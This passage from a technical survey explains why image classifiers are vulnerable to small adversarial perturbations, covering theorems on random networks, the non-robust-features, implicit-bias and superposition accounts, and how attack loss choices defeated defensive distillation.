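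Standard initialisation, the random setting of weights before training, does not shrink the derivatives this fast. It gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its unit receives, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. In a single linear unit, the weights and hence the derivatives then have a size of about 1/√d, and the signed step changes the output by about ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the average weight fixed. Starting with much smaller weights would reduce the gradient, but in a deep network it would also shrink the signal towards zero and prevent training.

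Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds at initialisation for ReLU networks with any number of fully connected or convolutional layers. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) A larger network has more paths from each input to the output, but its weights are smaller, and these two effects cancel exactly in the expected size of the gradient. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, makes the gradient smaller than the theorem predicts.

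The assumptions about random weights no longer hold after training, so the researchers tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels square by copying adjacent pixels. They then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute derivatives still grew in proportion to √d, which implies an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest. Vulnerability also increased with image size, but accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size.

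The extra pixels in this experiment were only copies. A network that averaged each block of copies would be no more vulnerable on the large images than on the small ones, but ordinary training did not produce one. Training on adversarial examples made vulnerability depend less on image size and eventually not at all, although accuracy had begun to fall by then. This may explain why the result differs from Tanay and Griffin's result with enlarged digits, since their linear classifiers were regularised strongly enough to reduce accuracy somewhat. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar dependence on size when they shrank real photographs from 256 pixels square instead of enlarging small ones.

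Another of their measurements may explain why a theorem about initialisation can still apply after training. During training, the average gradient shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap between the two widened in proportion to √d. They suggested that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradient behaviour they had at initialisation.

They also found that, across networks trained in several ways, the average size of the gradient almost determined how often an attack with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range succeeded. This is good evidence for the weaker reading of the linear explanation at very small budgets. The common budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, so the gradient can change more between the original input and the perturbed one.

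### Theorems about random networks

Later theorems go beyond the size of the gradient and prove that small perturbations change the predicted class. They all concern networks with random weights and a single output, whose sign gives the class. For a fixed input x and most draws of the weights, a perturbation much shorter than x changes this sign. The Euclidean length of x is about √d if its d entries have a size of about 1.

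Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, finds a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Because the layers narrow, the gradient cannot become very short anywhere near x, even though some hidden units switch off along the way. The gradient may still change direction, in which case the path turns with it.

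A single gradient step follows a straight line, so a proof that one step is enough must also show that the gradient stays nearly the same along that line. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU, the hidden layer must be somewhat wider than the input but not exponentially wide. For smooth activation functions, which lack ReLU's corner at zero, only the upper limit applies. In experiments on networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, one gradient step of limited size flipped the sign of the output in every trial. Networks with up to six hidden layers, which the proof does not cover, behaved the same way once they were large enough.

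Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, but they showed that the combined effect of all the jumps near x is small compared with the gradient itself. The proof relies on the narrowest layers, because a layer's output has at most as many dimensions as the layer has units. The guaranteed perturbation is still proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

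These results did not cover very wide networks, so extreme width might still have brought robustness. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) ruled this out for networks of fixed depth by removing the upper limit on width. It also allowed a much broader class of activation functions. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x. Because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output, the proof separates what x reveals about the weights from the remainder, which stays random and independent.

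All these networks are fully connected. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a one-step result for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. An earlier theorem by Daniely showed that such networks have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance, and it gave no method for finding them. The new theorem applies with a probability of at least 95%, and guarantees a step whose length does not grow with the size of the input. It requires a fixed depth, enough image positions, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too.

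### How a short path flips the sign

Daniely and Mehalel's proof sketch rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. For some constants a and C that do not depend on the size of the input:

- The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient of the output at x has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The second and third facts together imply that the gradient's length is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Suppose the output is positive, and follow the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C. The output falls by at least

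(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, the largest value the output could have had at the start, so the sign must flip. If the output starts negative, the same method works with a path that goes uphill instead. A single straight step of the same length also works, because the slope along the original gradient's direction also stays above 2C/3.

If a = 2 and C = 1, the path has length 4 and the output falls by at least 2.67. An input with 3,072 entries of size 1 has length 55.4, so the path is 7% as long as the input. An input with 150,528 such entries has length 388, so the same path is 1% as long.

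The output is bounded because it is a sum of many random terms that largely cancel. The gradient is a product of a fixed number of layer matrices, none of which shrinks a typical vector by much, so it is not small. It also barely changes, because its size is spread over so many entries that no small group of hidden units can alter much of it.

The third fact also requires a limit on how far a convolutional layer can stretch any vector. Standard results on random matrices do not give this limit directly, because a convolution reuses the same weights at every position, so its matrix is far from fully random. Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition, which splits the input into wave patterns. The layer acts on each pattern separately, so they could apply the standard results to many small matrices instead of one large one.

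### Why the distance cannot be much shorter

A network consisting of one random linear layer shows that ‖x‖/√d is nearly the best possible distance. The distance from x to the boundary of a linear classifier without a bias term is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between x and the weight vector w. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, and no attack can change the sign with a shorter perturbation. The boundary is more than ten times closer than this in only about 8% of draws.

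An input with 3,072 entries of size about 1 has a length of 55.4, but its distance to the boundary is only about 1. If the weights all have the same size, a signed step can cover this distance by moving each entry by about 0.018. The lower limit applies to random weights, but a trained classifier's boundary can be closer, as the tilted boundary shows.

### Existence and ease of search

Another argument derives adversarial examples from the distribution of the inputs, regardless of the classifier. It relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions. When this property holds, almost every point lies close to any region that contains a substantial share of the probability.

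Suppose a classifier divides a sphere of radius 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions into two halves at its equator. Each coordinate of a random point on this sphere follows almost exactly a standard bell curve, so about 95% of the points lie within a distance of 2 of the equator. This division is the best one for the classifier, because by the isoperimetric inequality any other division into two equal parts leaves the points at least as close to the other class overall. Daniely and Schacham credit Fawzi and colleagues with proving such results for the sphere, the ball and the cube in 2018.

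The argument depends on inputs that spread widely over the space, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that images do not do this. Neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases, so the distribution becomes more concentrated, and higher resolution ought to make classification easier. Daniely and Schacham also objected that a result covering every classifier would cover people, whereas adversarial examples are interesting because they do not fool people. The random-network theorems avoid this problem because they hold for any fixed input, and the vulnerability they describe comes from the network.

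Isoperimetry also gives no method of finding the nearby point. Montanari and Wu point out that it explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method as simple as the fast gradient sign method finds them. In a deep network, an adversarial example can exist even when one gradient step fails to find it.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width computes an almost constant function. Its output has the same sign for every input, so no adversarial example exists. (Montanari and Wu describe the required depth as exponential, but d³ layers are enough.) Isoperimetry does not apply to such a network because one class has no inputs. Montanari and Wu then considered deep random networks that give each sign to a substantial share of the inputs. On a sphere, isoperimetry guarantees that these networks have adversarial examples.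 But the function becomes rougher as depth increases, so the gradient at x predicts the output a short distance away less accurately. Montanari and Wu therefore expect a single step to find the examples less easily. A failed one-step attack on a very deep network would then be weak evidence that no adversarial example is nearby.

### What random weights cannot show

The theorems prove that a random network's output is sensitive to small changes in its input. A change in the output's sign is an error only in a network that has learned a task, because a random network has no correct answers.

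Training also makes the weights depend on the data, so the independence that the proofs rely on no longer holds. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. The bound on the output may not hold either, since training pushes the outputs for training examples away from zero. If the output at x became ten times larger while the gradient stayed the same, the path in the proof would have to be ten times longer. A path of the original length would be enough to flip the sign only if the gradient also became ten times larger.

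A theorem about most weights does not rule out robust ones. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, keep its output constant around each training point and still separate the classes, which a linear model cannot do. Training searches for unusual weights, and training on adversarial examples does find weights that make the network less sensitive to small input changes.

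The direct evidence on trained networks is more limited. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after rescaling each MNIST digit to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units; for these digits, ‖x‖/√d is 1. Montanari and Wu also cite a theorem that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not robust if they classify all their training examples correctly and the number of examples is at most √d. For photographs with 150,528 inputs, that means at most 387 training images.

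## How training makes networks sensitive

Most random weights make a network sensitive to small input changes, and ordinary training seldom finds the exceptions that make it robust. Three proposed explanations are patterns in the data, the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, and the way networks store what they have learned.

### Real patterns that small changes reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. It defines a feature as any function f that maps each input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every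 input, within the budget, to make y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but its average turns negative under attack.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image equals 0.02y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, where the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of any one number matches the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all the numbers reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.009, so the sign of the average matches the label for 98.7% of images. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 against the label, the average moves by 0.031, and its sign matches the label for only 10.4% of images. The pattern holds for new images, so a network that uses it has not overfitted, even though a person would see only noise.

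Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unperturbed inputs, so it rewards a pattern that a small perturbation can disrupt as much as a robust one that predicts the label equally well.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For each training image, they chose a target class and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the target class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

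| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad groups. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because every dog there received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would give the wrong answer on the test set. The 43.7% accuracy must come from something that indicates the correct class, most likely the perturbations.

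Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. Networks trained on samples of the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so reversing a feature affects them all. In support, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

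### Replies and objections

*Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only features he had shown to be robust. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target images. Leakage therefore accounts for some of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign of it in the fixed-target result.

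Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection by showing that the perturbations were not needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, unperturbed and with those wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that their result also held when the two networks had different architectures. Such networks must be sharing features rather than weights, and these features would help on the test set only if they were useful.

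Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without useful features. His attack moved an image towards the target class for one network while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on the test set, compared with 23.7% for ordinary perturbations. This result also counts against a simple version of Wallace's explanation, because the labels again matched the first network's predictions but the new network did not recover the first network's abilities.

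Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixels run from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand max-norm changes of up to 0.9. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability here came from fitting the wrong labels.

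Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They still claim that fixing faults such as overfitting will not remove adversarial examples, because some of them exploit patterns that help on ordinary inputs. The evidence supports this narrower claim well.

The strongest later objection, made by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, concerns what "useful" should mean. They followed the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues to make training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on these sets in four ways: with labels, and without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They scored each network by its classification accuracy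 as a fraction of what the same method achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst score over the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

These scores do not contradict the definition that Ilyas and colleagues gave, because a pattern can predict a label without helping a network fill in a hidden patch. But they weaken the idea that fragile features are a property of the data alone, since the learning method helps determine which patterns a network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues also retested a second claim from 2019, that ordinary training on a "robust" version of the dataset gives a robust network. Robust accuracy was only 12.37% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a max-norm budget of 4/255.

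### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, even when the loss does not distinguish between them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and first studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) showed that it can also make networks fragile. The result concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data that fall into well-separated clusters. If trained indefinitely, such a network classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but it fails under much smaller perturbations than another network of the same kind could withstand. The result applies only to the limit of training, and assumes that the network has already reached a point where it classifies the whole training set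 correctly.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows what the fragile solution looks like after a finite number of training steps. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. An input is a centre plus noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Half of the network's hidden units add to its output and half subtract from it, and the sign of the output gives the class.

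They proved that, with high probability, gradient descent makes every hidden unit approximate the average of all the cluster centres in its class. The resulting network classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly, but its robust accuracy is almost zero against perturbations of length proportional to √(d/k). A network with one hidden unit for each cluster would withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d.

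The gradient at the logits, p − y, roughly explains the averaging. The outputs are close to zero at the start of training, so this gradient has a size of about one half for every example. Each cluster in a class therefore contributes about equally to the weight update, and the sum of these contributions points towards the average of the cluster centres. This average already separates the classes, so training does little to make the network distinguish the clusters.

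Suppose there are ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class. Let s₊ be the dot product of the input with the sum of the positive centres, and s₋ the same for the negative centres. Up to a constant factor, the averaging network computes ReLU(s₊) − ReLU(s₋). At the centre of a positive cluster, s₊ is 3,072 and s₋ is 0. Subtracting a tenth of every positive centre from this input and adding a tenth of every negative one makes both s₊ and s₋ 1,536, so the output is zero and the input lies on the decision boundary. This perturbation has length √307.2, or about 17.5.

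Centres of opposite classes are 78.4 apart, so no classifier can protect all of them against perturbations longer than 39.2. With 100 clusters, the averaging network's boundary would be only 5.5 from each centre, though this limit would stay the same.

The theorem requires small initial weights, fixed output weights and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the condition on dimensions is probably much stricter than necessary.

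They also proved that labelling each example with its cluster, instead of only its class, leads gradient descent to a robust network. This remedy also depends on implicit bias, because a fragile network can fit the finer labels perfectly, but gradient descent does not lead to it. To test the remedy on real images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two. Networks trained with the original ten labels resisted attacks on the two-class problem better than networks trained with only the two merged labels. The same happened when they sorted MNIST digits into odd and even.

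The main difficulty for this account is that its data differ from real images. Photographs do not form perpendicular clusters, and the better-performing network in the CIFAR-10 experiment used the same ten labels as ordinary classifiers, which attacks fool easily. A defender could reply that each of the ten classes still contains many kinds of image, such as breeds of dog, which the network averages. Testing this would require even finer labels.

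Feature averaging would also explain why one perturbation fools several networks. The perturbation in the example depends only on the cluster centres, so it works on any network that has reached the averaging solution, whatever its initial weights.

### More features than dimensions

The third account concerns a layer's activations, the list of numbers it passes to the next layer. Many researchers think that networks represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has unit direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product

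vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

When the directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the readout is exact. But a layer with m activations can have at most m perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than m features in that layer, the features are in superposition, and the extra terms in the readout are interference.

The simplest case is three features in a plane, with their unit vectors 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Every pair then has a dot product of −0.5.

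| Features active at strength 1 | Activations h | Readouts of the three features |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is active, a ReLU after the readout removes the two negative values and recovers the features perfectly. If the other two are also active at strength 1, the first feature's readout is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features. This arrangement works well when the features rarely occur together, but an attacker can produce combinations that natural inputs rarely contain.

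In a wider layer, many weak features can together have the same effect as two strong ones. If a hundred features each have a dot product of −0.1 with the target's direction, activating each at strength 0.1 lowers the target's readout by 1. Small changes to many pixels add up in the same way, which makes a linear score fragile.

### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of features active in an input from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with a gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, apart from a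 dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes each network's training and test inputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should have weakened the effect they found.

They also ran the reverse experiment. Training the small networks on adversarial examples reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

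Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and took poorer reconstruction as a sign of more superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than those of the ordinary version. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training might also simplify the activations by making a network ignore fine detail. Even if the measure is sound, the experiment shows only that adversarial training reduces superposition. The claim that superposition makes real networks fragile remains untested.

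In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. The input numbers fall into k groups, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A linear network must pass the input through m activations, with m smaller than k. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation from the directions of the class features and compared it with the one found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a limit on the perturbation's size. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes and two activations, and 0.92 for 90 classes and 30 activations.

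This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the input gradient of a linear network is Jᵀ(p − y), which points in the predicted direction whenever only two classes have appreciable probability, whether or not the features interfere. Removing the bottleneck gave a better test. With m equal to k, the network gave each class a perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tested. With m held fixed, adding classes lowered robust accuracy. A shortage of dimensions is therefore enough to create adversarial examples in this task. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but do not claim that it is necessary.

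They also placed a bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention. For each attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed each class's logit and compared this with a prediction from the angles between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two activations in the bottleneck but only 0.16 with ten. With two activations, just two numbers determine the first-order changes in all ten logits, so much of the 0.89 probably results from the bottleneck itself. In networks without a bottleneck, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe which classes an attack affects, not how small a successful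 perturbation can be.

In a small single-author study, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but scaled 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and scaled the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. This is unsurprising because, at equal strength before scaling, a non-robust feature contributes 1/900 as much to the squared error as a robust one, so a network pushed to drop features would probably drop the non-robust ones first. The features also predict no labels, so they are non-robust only by analogy.

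### What would separate the accounts

All three accounts can apply to the same network. In the cluster example, s₊ − s₋ predicts the class on ordinary inputs but changes sign under a perturbation slightly longer than 17.5, so it behaves like a non-robust feature. The network learned it through gradient descent even though the data also contained robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation that works through interference activates combinations of useful features, and a new network can learn from these combinations.

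Each account also explains cases that the others do not. The cluster problem has far more dimensions than clusters, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the averaging network is fragile. Nakkiran's black and white images contain no fragile pattern, and the bottleneck in Stevinson and colleagues' networks left too few dimensions for a fully accurate solution.

In all three accounts, one perturbation can fool several networks because they share training data, but the accounts differ on what the networks have in common: fragile patterns, averages of the same clusters, or similar angles between features. Stevinson and colleagues tested the third explanation by changing how features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over between networks. Pairing the features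 raised this to 33%. When all the features were correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way every time, and 98% of attacks carried over. In real networks, Li, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples carried over well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. An explanation based on the images alone would not predict this difference.

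Finer labels on the same images could help distinguish implicit bias from superposition. If averaging is the main cause, finer labels should make a network more robust. If a shortage of dimensions is the main cause, they should make it less robust, because the same activations must represent more classes. The CIFAR-10 result of Li, Pan and colleagues supports averaging as the main cause, but ResNet-18 has 512 activations before its last layer, ample room for ten classes. A sharper experiment would vary both the fineness of the labels and the number of these activations, and measure the smallest perturbation that changes the coarse class. Repeating the relabelling experiment with the perturbations found at each setting would show whether those perturbations still contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary images.

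## Choosing the loss function

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class requires an attack, and most attacks work by increasing the cross-entropy loss. This loss has a tiny gradient when the network is confident and correct, and it can be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Either problem can make an attack fail even when the network is vulnerable.

### A weighted sum over the wrong classes

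In the input gradient, the correct class's logit has the factor p_c − 1, which is minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Dividing this factor among the wrong classes gives

∇loss = the sum of pᵢ·∇(zᵢ − z_c) over all wrong classes i

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to the input numbers. Each term points in the direction in which one wrong class gains fastest on the correct class, and that wrong class's softmax probability is its weight.

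With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin m, the correct class's logit minus the other one. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is −∇m multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is always positive, so a signed step to increase the loss changes every input number exactly as a signed step to decrease the margin would. The same is true of a Euclidean step rescaled to a fixed length. Saturation makes the factor small, but in exact arithmetic this would not change either step.

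With more classes, the ratios between the weights affect the direction. The ratio of two wrong classes' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Large logits therefore put nearly all the weight on the wrong class with the largest logit, while small logits spread it almost evenly across the wrong classes.

Take a toy classifier with twelve classes and one input number x, which starts at 0 and can move between −1 and 1. The correct class's logit is always 0. One rival has the logit −1.5 + 2x, and each of the ten other classes has −4 − 3x. At the start the rival's probability is 0.159 and the ten others have 0.130 between them, so the derivative of the loss is

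0.159 × 2 − 0.130 × 3 = −0.07

The attack therefore lowers x. At x = −1 the loss is 1.55, but the correct class still has the largest logit. At x = 1 the rival class has the largest logit, though the loss is 0.98. A better search would not help, because the loss is highest at x = −1. Multiplying every logit by 3 doesn't change any prediction, but it leaves the ten weak classes with almost no softmax weight, so the attack raises x and succeeds.

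### What rounding removes

Computers usually run networks in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. A probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 therefore rounds to 1. With two classes, this happens at margins above about 17.

| Logits | Wrong class's probability | Gradient at the logits in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.0067 | (−0.0067, 0.0067) |
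| 20 and 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 110 and 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | (0, 0) |
| 20 and 0, divided by 20 | 0.27 | (−0.27, 0.27) |

At a margin of 20, the correct class's entry is already zero, but the wrong class's entry is not, because 32-bit arithmetic can store very small numbers. The wrong class's entry also becomes zero at a margin somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers. Dividing the logits by 20 makes both entries nonzero again and doesn't change the predicted class.

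Losing even one entry can make a step fail. The earlier classifier with four inputs had logits 1.7 and 1.3, and a signed step of 0.1 changed its answer. Multiplying its weights by 50 gives logits of 85 and 65 without changing any prediction. The computed gradient now contains only the second logit's weights, so the signed step moves only the second and fourth inputs. In the original units, the gap between the logits falls from 0.4 to 0.1 instead of to −0.2, and the one-step attack fails. A second step would succeed, because the scaled gap is then only 5 and the computed gradient contains both logits' weights again.

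### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and others proposed, created this problem on a large scale. During training, it divides the logits by a temperature T before softmax. One network is trained on the ordinary labels at a high T, and its softmax outputs become the labels for a second network with the same design, trained at the same T. To give confident probabilities during training, the second network's logits have to grow about T times larger, and they stay that large when it classifies inputs at a temperature of 1.

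Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this growth on handwritten digits. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. Distillation cut the success rate of an earlier targeted attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, to 0.45%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported in the same month that distillation also resisted the fast gradient sign method. Saturation would explain this, since that method depends on a gradient that distillation had made almost zero.

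Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again when computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes to the pixel-changing attack. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so they detected no added robustness from distillation.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), removed softmax from the attack altogether. It compared seven objectives for reaching a target class t, some built from probabilities and some from logits. The most effective was

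max(0, the largest other logit − z_t)

The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times this quantity, which is zero once the target has the largest logit. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded when the constant was below 0.1. When it was above 1, the attack always succeeded but needed larger changes. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time.

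### Targeted and untargeted objectives

Carlini and Wagner's success did not require a new loss. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) explains why even a single signed step gets past distillation if it is targeted. For a targeted attack, the gradient at the logits is the probabilities minus the target's one-hot label. If a two-class network is certain of the right answer, the probabilities are (1, 0) and the target's label is (0, 1), so the gradient is (1, −1), the largest it can be. The gradient for an untargeted attack on the same input is (0, 0).

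The gradient sizes are reversed once the attack has succeeded and the model is confident in the wrong class. The targeted gradient vanishes, which does no harm because the attack has finished, and the untargeted gradient is at full strength.

The pixel-changing attack that distillation had stopped was also targeted. Against distilled networks, however, it used the derivative of the target's probability instead of its log-probability. The softmax derivative has that probability as a factor, which the logarithm would have cancelled, so the gradient is nearly zero when the target is very unlikely.

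Katzir and Elovici conclude that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network impossible to train, since training uses the same gradient. Their argument is convincing for defences that try to hide the gradient, but the conclusion is too strong for defences in general, because adversarial training leaves the gradient in place and makes the perturbation less effective.

A targeted attack needs a target class, and trying all of them takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every class and keeping the adversarial example closest to the original input. The paper therefore reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. On ImageNet, it approximates the last two with 100 random targets.

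### Margin, ratio and rescaled losses

Several losses for untargeted attacks are designed to avoid saturation. In the table, z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits, in descending order, and r is the wrong class with the largest logit. Each loss is written so that the attack increases it.

| Loss | Formula | Effect of multiplying all logits by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) − z_c | Changes the weights of the wrong classes |
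| Margin loss | z_r − z_c | Changes only the gradient's length |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (z_r − z_c) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | None on the loss |
| MIFPE | Cross-entropy of z/Δ, with Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ | None on the loss |
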